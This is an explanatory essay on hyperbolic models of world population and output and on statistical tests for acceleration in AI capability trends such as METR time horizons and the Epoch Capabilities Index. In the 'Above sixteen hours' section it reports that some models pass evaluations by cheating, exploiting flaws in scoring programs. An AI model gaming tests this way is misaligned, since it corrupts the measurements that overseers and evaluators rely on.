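N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where N is population and τ is the number of years left until the singularity. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, this corresponds to an exponent p of about 2.01. The growth rate is almost proportional to population, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. By this formula the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

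The best fit put the singularity at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years. In an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke, because the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The three researchers took the fit more seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, and they put their own error at about ten years.

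The demographer Harold Dorn wrote two years later that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* recounts. Other demographers pointed out that a population cannot double in less time than a pregnancy takes. They were right that the formula had to fail near the end of the curve, but it held up longer than Dorn predicted. The table compares the formula with standard population estimates, in billions.

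| Middle of the year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula gave. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, one of several follow-ups listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993, halfway to the date. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms has population still ahead in 1994. By then the actual population and the formula's figure were so close that the choice of population estimates could decide which was higher.

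The departure from the formula showed up much earlier in the growth rate than in the population level. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, when the formula gave only 1.7 percent. Actual growth then slowed while the formula's growth kept rising, but the population was already above the formula's level, so the slowdown was not apparent in the level for another 25 years. Tests of a hyperbola against recent data should therefore compare growth rates as well as levels.

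Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation did leave this out, but the paper proposed that societies deliberately stop the growth by cutting the average family to just over two children, and it mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as a possible method. The number of children per woman has since fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, mostly without such taxes. By von Foerster's formula, the world should have passed its present population in 2004. The United Nations now expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The US Census Bureau expects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092, according to Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026).

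### More people, more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for why such a simple curve had fitted for so long, adapting a model by the demographer Ronald Lee. When one farmer uses a better plough design, nobody else has to stop using it, so a single discovery can raise output everywhere. A larger population has more people who might make such discoveries. Before about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, and extra food led mainly to extra people. More people therefore produced more ideas, which raised output, which supported more people. Lee's and Kremer's work strongly influenced *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020).

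In a simple version of the model, output Y depends on technology A and population N, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A × N^α

The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker has less land to farm. If output per person always returns to a subsistence level m, the population that the land can support is

N = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

With α equal to one half, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 2 percent more people. Suppose also that each person adds the same small proportion c to technology every year, so that technology grows at the rate cN. Population then grows at the rate

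cN / (1 − α)

which is proportional to N. This is the growth equation with p = 2, almost exactly the exponent that von Foerster's group had estimated from the data.

Population and technology can feed each other without producing a singularity. They do so in Lee's equations, where growth is double-exponential and so never reaches infinity. Kremer's and Lee's models give nearly the same account of history, and the difference between them depends on details of how research responds to population that historians cannot observe.

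Roodman extends the loop to investment with a small example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills amounts to copying the economy, which doubles output. Doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much to invest, the economy adds four units to each input, raising it from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. If technology stayed constant, output would go from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

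Standard growth models avoid the acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the size of the economy. Robert Solow, who built the best known of them in the 1950s, did not explain what causes technical progress. Roodman concludes that such models produce steady growth only because economists assume it.

### A random walk towards infinity

A smooth hyperbola has no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman therefore built a model in which GWP receives a random shock at every moment. Informally, its growth rate is

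sY^B + d + shock

where s and d are constants and B, which corresponds to p − 1 in the growth equation, measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Shocks have lasting effects in this model. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so that a lost century early on can delay everything that follows.

Roodman's main series runs from 10,000 BC, when he puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That makes p about 1.55, so the growth rate doubles each time output becomes about 3.5 times as large. The estimate is eleven standard errors above zero, which is decisive evidence against constant growth within this model.

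Roodman then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. In a smaller set of twenty, one economy exploded before 3000 BC, while others still had not by AD 5000. The actual series fit the simulations well, staying mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. Half of the histories reached infinity by 1527. When he started the simulations from the actual output of 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side. The probability that growth would never explode was about 1 in 10^69.

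Roodman had hoped that the shocks would make infinity merely possible, but they made almost no difference. The tiny probability and the 16-year range are less informative than they look, because they account for random events and uncertainty about the model's parameters but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years had the same limitation.

To test the equation, Roodman fitted it only to the data before a given year and compared its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated paths. The next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the start of the Industrial Revolution. All four observations since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were correct, high and low results would be scattered at random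 instead of coming in runs. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier pattern implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

Roodman reads the projection of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as a forecast, because any system that grows faster as it gets larger tends to move further and further from a steady path. It could move down as well as up. When he added natural resources to a version of the model without shocks, the economy took off about a thousand years earlier, used up its resources and then collapsed. He thinks that if the long-run pattern continues, another economic explosion will happen, most plausibly through AI, but it would remain finite.

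The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had reached a related view in 2001. They fitted hyperbolic curves to both population and output and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They compared it to a phase transition, such as water turning to steam, in which an approaching infinity in the equations signals that the system is about to change its behaviour. Population growth is a modest example of this, because birth rates began to fall almost sixty years before the predicted date.

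### Growth in steps

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes the same record as a few long periods, each with a roughly constant growth rate much faster than the one before, rather than as a hyperbola. In Hanson's account, new ways of producing things start in a small part of the economy and grow at their own rate until they dominate the total. The whole economy then grows at that rate.

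Hanson fitted this idea to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. His preferred version combines three exponential curves and lets each new mode either displace the previous one or work alongside it. The change from hunting to farming was sharp because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming complemented each other, so the change to industry was gradual, and Hanson estimated that it would not be half complete until 2020.

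| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output from the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 |

To estimate the doubling time of a possible fourth mode, Hanson assumed that it would differ from industry about as much as earlier modes had differed from their predecessors. Farming's doubling time was about 250 times shorter than hunting's, and industry's was about 140 times shorter than farming's. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those two factors gives 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. A third ratio, between hunting and the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years, gives 2.1 weeks. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), the December 2000 version, describes the new doubling time in days. Hanson called his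 result "remarkably precise", but the agreement may be luck because it rests on so few transitions. His alternative model, a simple sum of four exponential curves, gives doubling times from less than three weeks to four years.

The timing is even less certain. If the economy doubled as many times under industry as it had under hunting or farming, the new growth mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The sum of four curves gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode industry resembles.

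Hanson's curves fit the data better than a hyperbola does. His preferred version has an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But his version has eight adjustable parameters (three growth rates, three starting levels and two for the transitions), while a hyperbola needs only three. Five extra parameters let a curve follow the bumps in a series more closely, even if the bumps are noise.

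The two descriptions are also closer than they seem. Output doubled about nine times in the hunting era before growth became 250 times faster, and nearly eight times in the farming era before growth became about 140 times faster. On average, the growth rate therefore rose by about 90 percent with each doubling of output, which corresponds to an exponent p of about 1.9, between Roodman's 1.55 and von Foerster's 2.01. If the same steps continued for ever, each mode would last a small fraction as long as the one before, and the total time would be finite. Hanson's sequence would then follow a hyperbola in steps, though he considers an infinite series of faster modes unreasonable.

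Whether past growth followed a hyperbola or a sequence of modes affects what to expect this century. If it followed a hyperbola, the growth rate should already be rising year by year, whereas under a sequence of modes it could stay constant for a long time and then change quickly, with little warning in the world totals.

### Two centuries of steady growth

Recent data better fit the staircase pattern, in which growth rates rise in steps. Output per person in the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier for most of the period, has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820, according to Roodman. World growth rose during the first half of the twentieth century, reaching about 5 percent around 1960, but partly because poorer countries were adopting existing methods. It has since returned to about 3 percent.

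Roodman's fit, by contrast, implies that growth in 2019 should have been about five times as fast as in 1900. The fitted curve is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2047. Its growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before that date, and 2019 was about five times closer to it than 1900 was. For 2026, the smooth version of the curve gives growth of about 9 percent a year, while the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1 percent. Hanson's preferred model is only a little more accurate. It implies growth of almost 6 percent in 2020, which it places halfway between farming and industry.

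The slowdown could be temporary. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and a century is short compared with a 12,000-year record. But if a century of slower growth doesn't count as evidence against the curve, it is hard to say what would, at least within the lifetime of anyone using it to forecast.

Some economists doubt that even constant percentage growth describes the frontier. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. An index that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2 percent at first and by 1 percent when it reaches 200, fifty years later. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same pattern across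 countries and periods, and finds that professional forecasts fit it too.

Further back, Philippon finds that the yearly gains stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, replies that what matters is how often such steps occur and how large they are. Philippon suggests that a step has a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of occurring each year. If that chance stayed constant and each step multiplied the gains by a similar factor, growth would be roughly exponential over the very long run, with no lasting rise in the growth rate. The steps would have to become more frequent or larger to match the rise in growth rates since ancient times, and three steps are too few to show whether they have.

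### The loop that broke

The demographic transition, in which countries shift from high to low birth and death rates as they get richer, explains much of the difference between the old record and the new one. Death rates usually fall first, so population grows very fast until families become smaller. This fast growth helps explain why world population exceeded the predictions of von Foerster's formula until the 1990s.

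Kremer's mechanism needs higher output to produce more people. Davidson points out that this stopped being true in the richest countries around 1880, because fertility fell while output per person rose. Extra output since then has mostly made people richer, although a larger population may still produce more ideas.

The world now has about six times as many people as in 1880, yet growth at the frontier is no faster. The simple version of Kremer's model implies that technology should be improving six times as fast. Davidson prefers semi-endogenous models, in which each further improvement in technology takes more research than the last. Keeping growth constant therefore requires a growing number of researchers. These models can reproduce both the acceleration before 1900, when higher output still led to a larger population, and the steady growth afterwards. They imply that economic growth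 will gradually slow if population stops growing.

Roodman raises a difficulty for this explanation. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. If population growth determines how fast output per person grows, that growth should have slowed too, but it hardly changed. The usual answer is that a rising share of people went into research, so the number of researchers kept growing quickly. That share cannot rise forever, so the past century's steady growth looks more like a coincidence of two trends than a law.

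Roodman's loop can also work without more births, because a richer society can spend more on research and equipment. Davidson accepts that this could produce hyperbolic growth with a constant population. But research would have to respond to spending so strongly that the enormous rise in research budgets over the past century should have raised the growth rate, which it did not. His objection is convincing for the economy since 1900. It would no longer be convincing if output could again increase the number of researchers, for instance because companies could build AI systems that do research.

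### What the early figures can bear

Almost all of the acceleration that the hyperbolas describe took place before governments kept economic statistics. Roodman's first output figure is the product of two guesses, a population of 4 million and an estimated subsistence income of $400 a person. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population history many of these studies use, joked that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

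Estimates of levels that are roughly right can still give badly wrong growth rates. If the world population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 5 million in 5000 BC, it grew by 0.0045 percent a year. Lowering the first estimate by a quarter, to 3 million, makes the growth rate 2.3 times as high, and raising it to 5 million makes the growth rate zero. Stone Age population estimates could easily be off by a million.

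The output figures are also partly based on the theory that researchers use them to test. The economist Brad De Long, whose series Hanson uses, calculated early output from population by assuming a fixed relation between income and population growth. This assumption is reasonable for societies near subsistence, but it means that the output series largely restates the population series, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

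Even so, the overall rise in growth is not in doubt. The modern rate of about 3 percent a year is hundreds of times faster than any plausible rate for the Stone Age. Even at 0.3 percent a year, an economy would have become about 4 × 10^15 times as large between 10,000 BC and AD 2000. The dispute is over how growth rose between the Stone Age and today. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on Roodman's draft, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution but that the evidence for a steady acceleration before it is weak. Hanson likewise cites genetic studies that could not reject constant exponential growth from two million years ago until 10,000 BC.

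Because the data for the middle of the record are unreliable, there are only a few events to study. Farming spread over thousands of years and industry over a couple of centuries, and the data points on either side of each change are not separate tests of a growth law. Kremer found more cases in regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology and denser populations. This supports the link from population to ideas better than another curve fitted to world totals could. But there were only a handful of these regions, they also differed in climate, crops and animals, and the evidence comes from a time when higher output still raised population.

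### Why the record cannot supply a date

Davidson examined Roodman's model closely for his own report and gives its dates little weight. The model's median year for reaching Davidson's threshold of 30 percent growth is 2043. But it calculates growth from the size of the economy without using the latest growth rate. Its median for 2020 was 7 percent, when growth at the frontier had recently been about 2 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the model therefore starts about halfway from 2 percent to explosive growth and skips the slower half of the acceleration.

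When Davidson adjusted the model so that growth in 2020 was 2 percent, the median date for 30 percent growth moved to about 2110 or later. With growth starting at 3.5 percent, roughly the world average over the previous twenty years, the median was about 2075. He doesn't claim that the adjusted versions are better, since the recent period may have been unusually slow. But changing this one assumption moves the date by 30 to 70 years, so a range of 16 years seems much too narrow.

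He also objects that Roodman's equation assumes the feedback loop between output and ideas is already running, which would be a problem even if recent growth had matched the curve. Someone who expects AI to restart the loop cannot use the equation to predict when, because it does not include the date of the restart. A new loop would also run through chips and software instead of births and farms, so there is little reason to expect the same exponent.

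The record is better evidence against the assumption that growth must stay near 3 percent. Growth has been near that rate for only about a century, after rising at least a hundredfold since the first farmers, and few people foresaw either the agricultural or the industrial transition. A forecaster who gives no chance to another large acceleration is relying on a short and unusual part of history. The size of that chance depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output. Two transitions in about 12,000 years suggest a probability of less than 2 percent per century. Hanson prefers to count doublings, and by that measure the next transition was already due when he wrote. The data give no reason to prefer either method, and the results are too far apart to average.

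A hyperbola can always be refitted to the latest growth rate, which pushes back the date when it reaches infinity. With Roodman's exponent, the output of an economy growing at 3 percent a year would become infinite in about 61 years. If growth is still 3 percent in 2050, the same calculation will again give 61 years.

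## Testing recent AI trends for acceleration

Unlike the early figures for world output, data on recent AI systems are detailed and well documented, but they cover only a few years. Each new generation of models also comes closer to the limit of what the tests can measure.

With a series this short, an analyst can look for acceleration in four steps. The first is to plot logarithms, so that a constant growth rate gives a straight line. The second is to fit lines to several windows, such as all the data and the last two years, and see whether the slopes differ. If they do, the third step is to ask how the rate changed. Writing y for the logarithm of the measure and t for time, three simple candidates are:

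- a constant rate: y = a + bt
- one change of rate, at date t₀: y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀)
- a steadily rising rate: y = a + bt + ct²

The second curve has slope b until t₀ and b + c afterwards. The third curve's slope rises by 2c every year, so its doubling time keeps shrinking, but the quantity never reaches infinity. A hyperbola would be a fourth candidate.

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so curves should be compared on data that the analyst did not use to fit them. New points should continue along the new trend line if the growth rate changed only once, and climb above it if the rate is still rising. An analyst who picks the date of the change, t₀, after seeing the data has in effect tried many dates, and one of them will often look significant by chance.

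The last step is to check the measure itself. New test questions, a new scoring rule or a ceiling on the score can bend the trend line even if the pace of AI progress has not changed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known series of this kind is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a public tracker from a non-profit that tests AI capabilities. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

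METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve for the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person a time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The probability is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50 percent horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about a tenth of the 50 percent horizon.

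### Three doubling times from one table

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and published doubling times for three windows. The last two columns of the table below convert the results from the new tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth a year | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
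| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 394,000 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9× | 255 million |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17× | 2.6 trillion |

Over ten years, the first and last rates produce growth that differs by a factor of about 6.5 million. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Ten more years of growth would extend that to about a thousand working years at the slower rate and nearly seven billion at the faster rate. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, but the choice of window matters more than anything else in the calculation.

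Falling doubling times across overlapping windows can show that the rate changed, but not whether it is still changing. A single change of rate would produce much the same pattern as continuing acceleration, because a window that starts later leaves out more of the slow years. Suppose the horizon had doubled every 280 days until the end of 2023 and every 88.6 days afterwards, with models released at even intervals. A line fitted to the data since 2019 would then give a doubling time of about 196 days, and one fitted since 2023 would give about 108. METR's estimate for the window since 2023 is 130.8 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161, which includes 108.

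Comparing separate periods is more informative. On the new tasks, METR estimates a time horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so the horizon doubled every 80 to 90 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, the doubling time was 113 days. Growth was no faster in the second period than in the first, which fits a single speed-up around the start of 2024.

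Each of these numbers is uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and that range alone would put the 113-day estimate anywhere between 76 and 182 days. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because all the models are tested on the same tasks and an unlucky selection of tasks tends to shift their horizons in the same direction.

The new tasks account for some of the apparent acceleration. They lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55 and 11 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. But the doubling time also gets shorter in later time windows with the old tasks, so the new tasks can't explain all of the acceleration.

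One forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024. It also attributes the increase to a one-off change. Developers began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. That spending could rise very quickly while it was a small part of the total, so the post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large part.

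### The March correction

In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The software was supposed to find the values of h and β that made the observed successes and failures most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². Such penalties are commonly used to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. A very capable model succeeds at most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50 percent near or beyond the length of the longest ones, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less.

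A correction of this size hardly affects a long trend, but it matters more over a shorter window. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 151 days, and lowering the later value by 20 percent raises that to 159. For the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the same cut raises the doubling time from 113 days to 130.

METR also tried other reasonable ways of fitting the curve, and most of them lowered the recent 50 percent horizons, some by as much as 35 percent. In one experiment, METR treated Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 successor to Opus 4.5, as having succeeded on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved, because its few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. Without those failures, the curve dropped more steeply at the long end.

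Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because of its strong results on a handful of machine-learning problems. The doubling time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 appears to be two months or less with all the tasks, but is between three and six months with only the private ones. A claim that growth sped up again in early 2026 would depend on about five tasks.

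### Above sixteen hours

METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to The Decoder, a news site. METR also had no measured human time for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so it used estimates. When METR compared such estimates with measured times, 80 percent were within a factor of four.

Scoring matters even more because some models pass tests by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours under its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours.

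METR published these figures about twenty weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon. Depending on the rule, they imply that the horizon stopped growing, doubled every eight weeks or doubled every month over that period. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

In mid-August, the latest addition to METR's tracker was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added on 8 May with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Because that figure is only a lower bound, the series was no longer useful for testing whether the trend was speeding up.

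A separate series, which measures how long a task models can do without writing out any intermediate reasoning, has risen sharply. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is far above the old trend, but it covers a single model, which came close to the limit of what the test can measure. This one result fits a jump, a new constant rate and a rate that keeps rising equally well.

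### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index has no such ceiling yet, because it combines many tests and harder ones can be added. Epoch AI gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, chosen so that a logistic function of their difference fits the observed results. This puts models on the same scale even if they have no tests in common.

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. This was about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. An update with data up to September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

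The update is close to a test on new data that can distinguish a single change in the growth rate from continuing acceleration. If the rate had been rising steadily, from 8 points a year in mid-2023 to 15 in early 2025, it would have averaged between 17 and 18 points a year over the two years to September 2026. The measured rate was instead slightly lower than before. The index therefore supports a single change of rate in 2024, followed by steady growth.

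Scores of individual models rise less regularly, and they are weak evidence of acceleration because a difference of two points in one score can change the result. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 11 points a year between the first two models and about 16 between the last two. If GPT-5 had scored two points higher, both rates would have been about 14.

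The timing of the change matches METR's data, but the two series are not fully independent because they cover many of the same models. Neither series shows what caused the change. Developers were increasing their compute throughout, and Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in labour, compute or other outside inputs.

### The super-exponential curve in AI 2027

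Some well-known forecasts assume that the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The accompanying timelines forecast extrapolated METR's horizons and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

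If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. This corresponds to an exponent of about 1.15 in the growth equation.

The blogger titotal published a long critique in June 2025. It objected that METR had only about a dozen record-setting models, and that many curves with very different futures fit so few points. It also objected that the assumed curve hardly depends on how capable AI systems are now. If the target is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches the target in 28 months from a horizon of 15 minutes. It takes 39 months from a horizon a thousand times shorter, which is less than a second. Exponential growth would take 42 and 87 months, respectively.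 The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings get shorter.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the curve. He and his colleagues had based it mainly on arguments about what long tasks require, and only partly on the fit to past data. A two-month project probably requires few skills that a one-month project doesn't, so later doublings should be easier than early ones. People can also keep working productively on projects of almost any length. If AI systems are to match them, the horizon must eventually become extremely long or infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity.

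The AI Futures Model, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and others released at the end of 2025, kept the assumption in another form. Each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the one before, so the horizon doubles faster and faster even if effective compute grows at a steady rate. The new model put the expected automation of coding about three years later than the previous model had, mainly because it assumed AI systems would help less before that point. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

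METR itself found that an exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. This counts against the super-exponential curve, but the data end before most of the fast growth. With data up to December 2025, a constant rate, two kinds of rising rate and a curve that levels off all fit METR's new series about equally well, and their forecasts for the following years differ widely. The critics are right that the data do not establish the super-exponential curve, but the data do not rule it out either, so the forecast depends on how convincing one finds the arguments about long tasks.

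### When the curve depends on the scale

The claim that horizons must eventually become infinite applies to one measure, and the same progress can follow a different curve on another. Ord gives the example of chess computers, whose Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady pace, which some papers describe as linear progress. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, so the same progress is roughly exponential when measured by strength.

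A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so a program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, every year. The same progress is linear when measured in Elo points and exponential, at 33 percent a year, when measured in odds.

The Epoch Capabilities Index works similarly, because a fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given test by a fixed factor. A steady gain of 14 points a year is therefore linear growth in the index but exponential growth in those odds. Taking the logarithm of the index before testing for acceleration would make this steady growth look like a slowdown.

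Whether growth is super-exponential can thus depend on whether we measure a quantity or its logarithm. Ord points out that a singularity would appear in both, because a quantity reaches infinity on a given date if and only if its logarithm does. A forecaster who expects a singularity in the odds must therefore also expect the index to depart from its linear trend and rise towards infinity.

The time horizon raises a different problem. Like the average time between mistakes, it becomes infinite when reliability merely reaches 100 percent. Suppose that an AI system has a 6 percent chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, and that engineers reduce this by one percentage point every six months. The system has even odds of finishing a task of length

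ln 0.5 / ln(1 − error rate)

which is 11 hours at first. The table follows the two measures.

| Months | Chance of a fatal mistake each hour | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 11 hours |
| 12 | 4% | 17 hours |
| 18 | 3% | 23 hours |
| 24 | 2% | 34 hours |
| 30 | 1% | 69 hours |
| 36 | 0% | Infinite |

The METR horizon takes 18 months to double from 11 to 23 hours, but only six months to double from 34 to 69 hours. It follows an almost perfect hyperbola with a singularity after three years, while the error rate falls linearly. Ord notes that a system with an infinite METR horizon might still be poor at learning from experience or producing original ideas, abilities that METR's task suite does not test.

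This weakens one of the arguments for the curve in *AI 2027*. Horizons may well grow super-exponentially as reliability approaches 100 percent, but this does not imply that research ability or the speed of AI progress will too.

A forum post titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how extreme the effect can be. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate equals people's. On this definition, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, because the model had nearly caught up with the people METR had hired, who lacked strong incentives to succeed. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would be 35.9 minutes.

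### How early an observer could tell

Even with a perfect measure, observers might detect acceleration too late. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would need to see to tell whether AI research was progressing at a steady pace or accelerating. In their model, each improvement arrives after a random wait. The average wait stays constant if progress is steady, but if it is accelerating, each improvement makes the next one arrive faster by a factor of e^ℓ.

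The test makes the observer's job unrealistically easy. The observer knows the initial pace and the value of ℓ, sees every idea at the moment it arrives, and has only to choose between the two cases after a set number of ideas. For a 5 percent risk of error in either direction and a small ℓ, the number required is approximately

n = 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

The first few waits contain almost no information, because the two cases start at the same pace. Later waits differ more and more, so the total evidence grows as ℓ²n³. To tell the cases apart, the observer needs this total to pass a fixed level.

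In the example from the discussion of hyperbolic growth, the exponent is 1.39, each idea doubles the efficiency of AI software, and the first idea takes 4.5 months on average. Then ℓ is 0.39 × ln 2, or 0.27, and each idea comes about 1.3 times as fast as the one before. The approximation gives 7.6 ideas, and the exact answer is nine. The ninth arrives after 17.3 months on average, when research is running at eleven times its original pace. The model's singularity follows an average of 1.67 months later, with a 90 percent range from 0.85 to 2.8 months.

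Smaller ideas give an earlier warning, because the observer sees more of them.

| Each idea improves software by | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

A real observer would need more ideas to detect acceleration. If the initial pace is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the number needed to rise by about 60 percent, though they have not proved this. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. For comparison, METR's horizon doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, though a doubling is not an "idea" in Li and colleagues' sense.

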